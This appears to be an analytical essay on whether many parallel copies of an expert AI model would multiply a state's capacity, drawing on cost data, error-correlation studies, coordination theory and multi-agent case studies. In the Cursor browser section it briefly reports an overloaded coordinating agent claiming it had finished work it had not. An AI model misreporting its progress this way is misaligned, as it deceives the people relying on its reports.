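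Two points in Ord's own paper limit the objection. Owners can choose how much reasoning to buy for each task, so they might spend a thousand times the normal amount on a hard problem and nothing extra on an easy one. A defence ministry that wants a few exceptional designs may not mind that it can't afford a million copies. Developers can also use expensive reasoning to train a cheaper model, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure called it thousands of times to look further ahead. This produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves, so that it played better without searching, and repeated the process. If the same method works for expert reasoning, the hundredfold cost falls mainly on training, and the number of copies owners can afford recovers.

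### What the evidence on prices shows

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates ranging from about threefold, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. In September 2026 Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, estimated the rate of decline at 13-fold a year.

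If the price falls 13-fold a year, a hundredfold premium disappears in less than two years. At fivefold it takes nearly three years, and at threefold about four. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch made a similar reply to Ord's later writing on the subject, arguing that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast and that the data behind his argument are thin. So Ord's objection, if correct, describes a delay, which matters for how sudden the change would be. At the 13-fold rate, a fixed budget would pay for about a quarter more copies each month. A rival would have months to notice that increase, though less time than it takes to train an engineer or build a submarine.

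Prices at a fixed level of performance are a poor guide to what the newest models cost on the hardest tasks, and the first expert-level system will be among the newest. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to measure these costs from a METR chart that plots the length of task an agent can finish against the money spent. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, and compared the result with $120 an hour for a software engineer. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour while failing half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks.

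He also warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older one, which may have made them look several times too expensive. Another weakness of his method is that it uses the spending limit at which an agent reaches a certain level, and a few costly successes on very long tasks can raise that limit well above the cost of a typical task. In 2025, Epoch counted the tokens GPT-5 actually used and estimated that it cost $1 to $10 for an hour of software work that would cost $50 to $100 from a person. The evidence that agents had already become as expensive as engineers is therefore weak, but both calculations come from a period when the best agents could handle only a few hours of work.

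A more recent figure comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. If agents add two-thirds of a person's work, as the survey answers imply, the equivalent of a full researcher costs about $3,600 a day, or $900,000 over 250 working days. Few governments pay their engineers that much. The running cost is lower than the list price, perhaps by half if Epoch AI's guess at OpenAI's profit margin still holds. Researchers who don't pay the bill themselves may also use agents for jobs of little value. Even so, expert work doesn't seem to become almost free as soon as a model can do it.

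The cost of running agents also suggests that the formula overestimates the number of copies. In May 2026 a million tokens of output from GPT-5.5 cost $30, so eight hours of writing at 50 tokens a second would have cost about $43. OpenAI's researchers used an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day, which works out at roughly $420 each. Newer models and faster service may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from what agents read, which also reduced Epoch's count of copies fortyfold.

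AI copies could have a large military effect even if they cost more than human workers. If a state has fifty people who can do a certain kind of secret work and can't find more, it may be willing to pay $3,600 a day for an AI copy that can do it. The supply of chips would then limit the number of copies more than the price would. Ord's objection is strongest in this case, because a hundredfold increase in reasoning uses a hundred times as many chips, whatever the state is willing to pay.

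### Do copies multiply gradually?

Another objection is that copies, though cheap, will not arrive all at once. Companies already run millions of copies of weaker models, and the computing power behind them is growing steadily. On this view, little changes on the day a model reaches expert level, because the previous model was nearly as good and already ran in large numbers. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, the share of tasks done by AI systems and the number of "digital workers" available for each task both increase gradually as computing power grows.

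The data on computing support the premise. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agents in particular grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This growth is fast, but it shows no sudden break.

Proponents of the copying argument can reply that a large existing fleet makes a jump easier. An operator can load new weights onto chips that already run the old model, so if the success rate rises from 1% to 15%, the number of successful attempts rises fifteenfold within days. Whether this happens depends on how much better each model is than the last. At OpenAI, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose less than threefold in seven months, which is fast but far short of fifteenfold. On this evidence, the gradualists are right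 about the supply of AI work, at least in research.

They are less clearly right about an organisation's total output, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than computing. Suppose people do 99% of an agency's work and agents do 1%. The staff stays the same size and the agents never improve, but the agents' work grows 3.4-fold a year with the supply of computing. Total output, starting at 100, is 102 after one year, 111 after two, 138 after three, 233 after four and 553 after five. An observer would see very little change for three years. Output then more than doubles in the fifth year alone, an increase that would take 22 years if the agency instead expanded its staff by 4% a year. By AI Impacts' measure that is a moderate discontinuity, even though computing grew at a constant rate throughout.

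The calculation assumes that agents can do any of the agency's work and that its share of the world's chips stays constant. The second assumption is doubtful for a government.

### What a state could command

Most AI chips are already used to serve paying customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* doubts for this reason that a developer would turn its training cluster over to running millions of copies for its own purposes. Demand is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's rough indicators show the number of tokens used growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for capacity, and by May 2026 Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. A government that wants a large share of the chips must outbid these customers, take their capacity by law, or build its own.

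Governments have owned much less computing. In 2024 CSET examined the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to public and donated computers. One machine, Summit, supplied about 87.5% of the pilot's computing with some 27,500 AI chips. The United States as a whole now has more than five million. The country has received 72% of the computing shipped worldwide since 2022, against about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Companies own nearly all of that computing, and an intelligence agency can't simply send them its files. Copies that read secret reports or weapons designs must run on chips in buildings and on networks that the government has cleared for such material.

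A rich state could afford to build a secure site big enough for the worked example. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the same cost per watt, the 140-megawatt site would cost a little over $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The site could run 1.5 million copies by the simple formula, or 15,000 if expert work needs a hundred times the reasoning. That would be a large investment for 15,000 workers, but not an absurd one if the state has no other way to get them.

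A national emergency project could be far larger. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 if it spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of its economy as it spent on the Apollo programme. This much computing would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could find the power, because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the Defense Production Act would let the government prioritise its own orders. Just pooling the country's existing resources would multiply the computing behind the largest project four- or fivefold.

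Berg and Ho considered a single enormous training run. Running copies is easier to arrange, because the chips can be spread across many sites, so no one site needs all the electricity. By the simple formula, 27 million chips could run about 400 million copies, or 4 million with Ord's hundredfold increase in chips per copy. Berg and Ho's doubts apply to both training and running copies. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for such a project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

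To compare countries, Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or other useful output, at a given quality. Dividing it by the tokens each copy needs per second gives the number of copies the country can run. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) suggests a similar measure, which multiplies the useful output per watt by the power a country can use. Hazy Research calculates that adding people's own computers to the data centres would raise US inference capacity by 30 to 40%. This would help a defence ministry less, because its agents need a lot of memory and can't run on the public's laptops.

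A country's total computing capacity can be a misleading measure when governments differ in Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay before they can put that capacity to use. For example, one country might be able to produce 3 billion tokens a second, but its government can redirect only 1% of that within a week of deciding to, and 20% within a year. Another might be able to produce 500 million, and its government can redirect 40% within a week. At 50 tokens a second per copy, the first government could run 600,000 copies after a week and the second 4 million, so the second would have the larger workforce in a short crisis even though its country has a sixth of the computing capacity. After a year, the first could run 12 million copies and the second still 4 million.

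Both measures need to be defined more precisely before they can be used. "A given quality" would have to specify how much a copy reads as well as how good its answers are. Otherwise, the same chips could be rated at either 500 million or 20 billion tokens a second. Latency also depends on the job. A ministry that wants copies to search published software for flaws could start as soon as a developer agrees to move capacity away from its customers. If it wants them to work on secret designs, it first needs security-cleared buildings with chips in them, which take years to prepare.

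## When many independent attempts help, and when they repeat the same mistake

The simplest way to use a large number of copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any answer that works. If each attempt has a chance p of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that nearly always fails on one try can therefore be as useful as an expert to an owner who can pay for hundreds of tries.

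This works only under two conditions. The attempts must be independent, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't make the next copy's failure more likely. The owner must also be able to recognise a success. At p = 1%, 300 attempts contain three good answers on average, which are little use to someone who can't tell them from the other 297. A program that tries to break into a computer usually meets the second condition, because the owner can see whether it got in. A forecast of what a foreign government will do next year doesn't, because the owner can't check it until then.

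### Repeated attempts with and without a check

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much repeated attempts improved the results of the language models of the time. They used three sets of tasks whose answers could be checked automatically (formal proofs, programming contests and real software faults) and two sets of mathematics problems whose answers could not. Models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, or 250 for the software faults. All attempts at a problem started from the same prompt, with no access to one another, and differed only because the software chose each token partly at random.

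The gains were large when fixes could be checked automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, the set of software faults, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

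The gains slow down as attempts accumulate. Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, often follows a curve of the form exp(ak^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative. Fitting this curve to the two SWE-bench figures gives 39% after 25 attempts, 56% after 250 and 70% after 2,500. The 70% is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it gives a rough idea of what a tenfold larger fleet might add. Gains can continue for a long time. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem.

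Extra attempts helped much less without a way to check the answers. When a small version of Meta's Llama 3 went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without the answer key, by taking the most common answer, using a second model trained to score answers, or combining the two. With the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

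Voting stops improving as copies are added because it settles on the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with the rest scattered among many other answers. A vote among 1,000 copies would then be right only about 2% of the time, because with that many votes the more common wrong answer almost always wins. In this case, adding copies makes the owner more confident in the result even though it is more likely to be wrong.

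Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the best one answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%. Adding weaker models to a vote doesn't have to lower its score. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But when these models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

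At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper cites as a sign that the models collectively have the needed knowledge. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include a correct one 98.7% of the time. High coverage is impressive only when a lucky guess is unlikely or the reasoning is sound. Brown and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and judged more than 90% of it sound, so a better checker would have had sound solutions to select.

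Automatic checks can also be wrong. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Rejecting a good answer does less harm than accepting a bad one, because it mostly means that more attempts are needed.

### Problems that no number of copies will solve

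The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to an average success rate gives predictions that are far too high. If every attempt had been 15.9% likely to fix any given software fault in SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all the faults, but 44% remained. The gap was even wider for Gemma-2B, a very small Google model that solved 0.02% of contest problems on the first attempt. If it had had an equal chance on every problem, it would have solved 86% of them after 10,000 attempts, but it solved 7.1%.

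A model can solve some problems but not others, and its average success rate doesn't show this difference. In the invented example below, the model succeeds on 5% of first attempts in both cases.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

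If half the problems are beyond the model's ability, no number of copies can raise the share solved above 50%. An owner who tests the model with one attempt per problem can't tell which column applies, so could badly misjudge what a thousand copies would achieve.

Brown and colleagues ran eight models from the Pythia family on the contest problems, and none solved a single one in 10,000 attempts. They suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code. As they point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, but the number of attempts could be impractically large. In such a case the owner needs a better model. Even when a weak model makes some progress, repeated attempts may be an inefficient use of computing. With the same amount of computing, the large Llama 3 nearly always did better than the small one on programming contests,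 though the small one solved more of the MATH problems.

Laboratory tests show a similar spread. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the success rate on individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports working designs for 14 of the 15, after tests with outside laboratories. When a limited number of designs all fail on a target, success may still be possible, but the 20% average doesn't show how many more designs it would take.

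### What a thousand shared judgments are worth

Much skilled work, including most forecasting and assessment, produces a judgment that nobody can check in time. Averaging several judgments still helps if their errors cancel out. Suppose n judgments are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the average, a measure of its error, is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judgment. With independent judgments it would be 1/n times. The n correlated judgments are therefore worth

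n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and stops there.

| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the copies' errors are correlated at r = 0.2, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies is about as accurate as averaging five independent ones. Suppose each copy estimates how many missiles a rival has and is typically off by 100. If the errors were independent, the average of a thousand estimates would be off by about 3. At r = 0.2, it would be off by about 45, and using a million copies would not improve it.

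Weak correlation can also severely limit a search that has a perfect check. In the earlier example, where half the problems were impossible, the correlation between two copies' successes is only about 0.05, yet it cuts the final score from 100% to 50%. Both this ceiling and the stalled vote occur because copies of one model struggle with the same problems.

### How often models make the same mistakes

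The best measurements compare different models, which should make more independent errors than copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. In the 71-model collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

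The comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. A mistake in the answer key also looks like a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one where all 37 chose the same wrong option. Some of those may be faults in the test. In the repeated-sampling experiment, the larger Llama 3 had only one grade-school problem that it failed on all 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

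Agreement rates can't be used directly in the formula, but Kim and colleagues also measured a correlation. They had 20 models score how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared those scores with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Twenty such models would be worth about one and a half independent ones. This probably exaggerates the problem, because any quirk in a human score shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. But even at half that correlation, twenty models would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

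The most important finding for expert-level systems is that more accurate models had a larger proportion of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The total number of shared errors can still fall, because these models make fewer errors overall. But a second model is least likely to catch the errors that remain.

This makes one model a poor substitute for an automatic check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An owner who replaces human checkers with more copies would lower the apparent cost per accepted result, but would unknowingly accept more bad results.

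### Making copies differ

Simple remedies seem to do little. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others, who found that programs written by a model vary less than those in its training data, and that neither new prompts nor more randomness fixed this. Using several models helps somewhat, but Kim and colleagues write that it is "not a panacea". In the larger collection of answers, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic design about 8 points more often. An owner who avoided both kinds of pairing would still face most of the shared error.

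Giving copies different information should work better when the evidence is misleading. If one group reads intercepted messages and another studies satellite images, a forged message can fool only the first group. It won't help if the error is in the weights, such as a false belief about how a foreign army is organised, because every copy has that belief regardless of what it reads. The Colombian benchmark paper likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from tying answers to source documents, not from consensus.

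Lowering the correlation r from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the limit from the equivalent of five independent judgments to ten, while adding copies beyond the first hundred at r = 0.2 gains almost nothing. A ministry that wants better judgments should therefore spend on a second developer's model, or a second source of evidence, before it buys more chips.

An owner can also turn a judgment into something a machine can check, though few military judgments allow this. Brown and colleagues suggest translating an informal mathematical argument into Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step. One correct attempt in a thousand is then enough, no matter how many copies made the same mistake.

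### The 950-agent search

Anthropic's search of DNA databases in September 2026 shows what many copies can do when each examines different material. The copies looked for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. According to Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), conventional software sorts such enzymes by features that researchers choose beforehand, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for. Human experts notice them, but there are too few experts to read billions of sequences. This is very close to the shortage of experts that, according to the copying argument, AI copies would end.

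Anthropic's enzyme search used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). That is about 227,000 tokens per session, close to Epoch AI's figure for how much a person thinks in an eight-hour day. The agents started with about 200,000 enzymes and used an average of about 1,100 tokens for each, so they must have relied on ordinary programs for most of the initial filtering. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

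One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from viruses that infect bacteria. Claude had found an unusual series of repeats in the DNA beside their genes, somewhat like those that led biologists to CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Yoon and colleagues traced this finding to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Every copy has the same signals, so any of them might have found the pattern, but all 949 sessions could also have missed some other kind of oddity for the same reason. Experts would have to go through what the agents discarded to find out.

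Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report divides the work in two. The search ran without human intervention and ended with written reports for human reviewers. The authors then directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are compatible if "discovery" means flagging something odd, but much less so if it includes working out what it was.

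Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team hadn't published but had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

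If the search was as unguided as Anthropic says, the agents found in a day something that specialists considered worth years of study. That supports the copying argument even if the specialists found it first. If people steered the search, the result is better evidence of what a good team can do with fast assistants. No public evidence shows that the Copenhagen data reached the model, but an independent search on a question whose answer nobody has yet shared with an AI company would be a better test.

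Critics also disputed the value of the find. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Anthropic's scientists have shown in the laboratory that the repeats are active during infection, but they don't know what the system is for, and they haven't shown that the enzyme works. The article nevertheless described narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring as legitimate scientific work.

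The agents had no automatic check for whether a candidate mattered. They ranked candidates by their own judgment, and people did all the laboratory work. Anthropic could probably run fifty times as many agents next time, but if the agents returned a thousand candidates instead of twenty, the same few scientists would have to test them.

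## Coordination between copies and work that must be done in order

The enzyme search was easy to divide because each agent could judge its own batch of sequences without waiting for the others. Designing a missile, writing an operating system or planning a campaign is one large task whose parts depend on one another. A thousand copies can add only so much to such a task, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and the copies have to keep their separate pieces consistent.

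### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the effect of waiting in 1967. Suppose n workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves, and the rest is serial work, which has to proceed one step at a time. They then finish faster than a single worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

For example, a project might take one engineer 1,000 days, of which 50 are serial. A thousand engineers could finish the other 950 days of work in a little under a day, so the project would take about 51 days, a speed-up of 19.6. With any number of engineers, the project would still take more than 50 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

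| Serial share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The law applies to people as well, so it doesn't make copies worse than human workers. But it means a state that already has a good team gains little by enlarging it. Fifty engineers would finish the project in 69 days, and adding another 950 would save only 18 days.

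The law assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. A thousand engineers could each take a separate project and, after 1,000 days, have finished a thousand projects instead of one. This would greatly help a state that wants many separate results, but not one that needs a particular weapon before a war starts.

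*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI agents by treating the unfamiliar parts of a task as serial, because a person has to think them through. On that assumption, adding agents to unfamiliar work achieves little. The assumption suits agents that still need direction, but for systems that can do the unfamiliar parts themselves, only the steps that depend on earlier results remain serial.

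### Communication and duplicated effort

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time from the people who must teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 people and 499,500 for a thousand. If each person spent one minute a day with every colleague, this would take 49 minutes of each person's day in the smaller team and more than 16 hours in the larger one.

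Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, later put waiting and communication into one formula for the speed-up:

n / (1 + a(n − 1) + bn(n − 1))

Here a is the share of the work that must be done in order, and b is the communication burden that each pair of workers adds. If a is 1% and b is 0.01%, ten workers are 9.1 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 34 times as fast, but a thousand are only 9 times as fast. In that case, an owner with a thousand copies would get the work done faster by running only a hundred of them.

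Researchers working in parallel also often make the same discovery. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model of growth, in which the output of new ideas rises in proportion to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers produce a thousand times as many ideas. At 0.75 they produce about 178 times as many, and at 0.5 only about 32 times. Economists have not settled the value of λ.

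Some of this duplication happens because competing laboratories don't tell each other what they are working on. A single owner of a thousand copies can give each one a different question, which should raise λ. But if copies with the same weights choose their own questions, they will tend to have the same idea.

### Which costs copies avoid

Copies spare their owner the cost of recruitment and training, as well as slow conversations, rivalry over promotion and departures for better salaries. They may also need to pass work between them less often. In Demirer and colleagues' theory of automation, an employer who gives one person a broad job must pay for all the skills it requires, while one who splits the job must pay for passing unfinished work between people. Every copy has all the model's skills, so there is much less reason to split the job.

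Other coordination problems remain, some of them in a new form. A human engineer learns a project once and remembers it for years, but a copy can only work from a limited amount of text at a time, and it starts each session with only the notes that earlier sessions left. Copies that edit the same material can overwrite one another's work, and a later copy can take an earlier one's mistake as fact. Somebody also has to combine the results.

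Copies can communicate quickly, but their messages take up the same limited space as their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team therefore has to compress what each member knows into messages, losing some of it, while a single agent can see everything it has done so far.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. The third had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same total amount of reasoning, so each agent in a larger team had less.

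On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for one agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third examined its operations. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, and every kind of team did worse, scoring between 17% and 34.6%. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team divided these steps among separate agents, even though each step was quick and depended on the one before, and then used its budget on messages between them.

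Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, including repairs to real software. This is discouraging for the copying argument, which concerns systems good enough to work alone. But an owner adds copies to get more thinking, while Kim, Gu and colleagues made each team share the budget of one agent, about 4,800 tokens per trial. Their experiment is good evidence that splitting a sequential task is wasteful, but much weaker evidence about the value of a thousand agents with a full budget each.

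Anthropic's research tool had no such restriction. Its lead agent divides a question among several others, which search at the same time and report back. The programmer Willison (2025), summarising the company's account, reports that a team of Claude models did 90.2% better than one agent on Anthropic's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the team split the companies among its agents and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly and failed. Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

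A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the team of agents used about 15 times as many, so the improvement required nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent used. Early versions also started 50 agents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warned in June 2025 that such teams were poorly suited to work with many dependencies, and that programming was harder to divide among agents than research.

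Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on programming. They gave teams of one to five agents projects of twenty small parts, and varied how many of the parts depended on others. Extra agents helped most when the parts were mostly independent, and hardly helped when they were mostly dependent. On the most serial projects, teams with assigned work were 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

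The results also depended on who assigned the work. When the researchers allocated the parts in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36. When the agents divided the work among themselves, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started on parts that depended on work not yet done. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organised teams did spend less time waiting for their slowest member, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached.

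A coordinator can also stop mistakes from spreading. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams whose members checked one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while agents that worked separately made slightly more errors than a single agent. The teams with both a coordinator and direct messages had the most trouble coordinating, apparently because the arrangement was too complicated to follow.

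### Sixteen agents and one bug

In larger projects, the same task can be easy to divide at one stage and impossible to divide at the next. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in early 2026. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents started from scratch and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

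Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again. No agent was in charge. At first this worked well, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could choose a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small program and tried to get the compiler to compile it.

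Then the agents turned to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel either compiles and runs or it doesn't, so it amounted to a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and while this continued, sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini made the problem divisible again by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a further search.

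The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though it relied on GCC for one early stage on ordinary PCs. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get the model to fix several of the remaining faults. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

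The project is strong evidence that copies can share a large task for little money. It also depended on two things that a secret weapons project might lack. A person worked out how to divide the kernel problem, and a correct compiler already existed to compare against. A project to build a new kind of weapon would have no finished example to use in the same way.

### Hundreds of agents

Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. His later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the first ways Cursor tried to organize the agents, which failed.

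In the first version, all agents had equal status and recorded their tasks in a shared file. To prevent clashes, an agent had to lock the file while changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got only as much done as two or three would. Without locks, the agents got in each other's way less, but they made only small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

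Cursor then had one agent make the plan and another direct a set of workers to carry it out. This worked better, but all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change when one of them discovered a problem. Giving both leading roles to one agent removed the rigidity but overloaded the agent, which stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said it had finished when it hadn't.

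In the version that worked, a top planner divides the project and hands large portions to planners below it, which can divide them further. Workers complete single tasks on their own copies of the code, never communicate with one another, and report to the planner that requested the task. This avoids most of the communication that Brooks described. If every planner handles ten subordinates, a thousand workers need 111 planners and 1,110 lines of communication, compared with 499,500 if every worker could communicate with every other worker.

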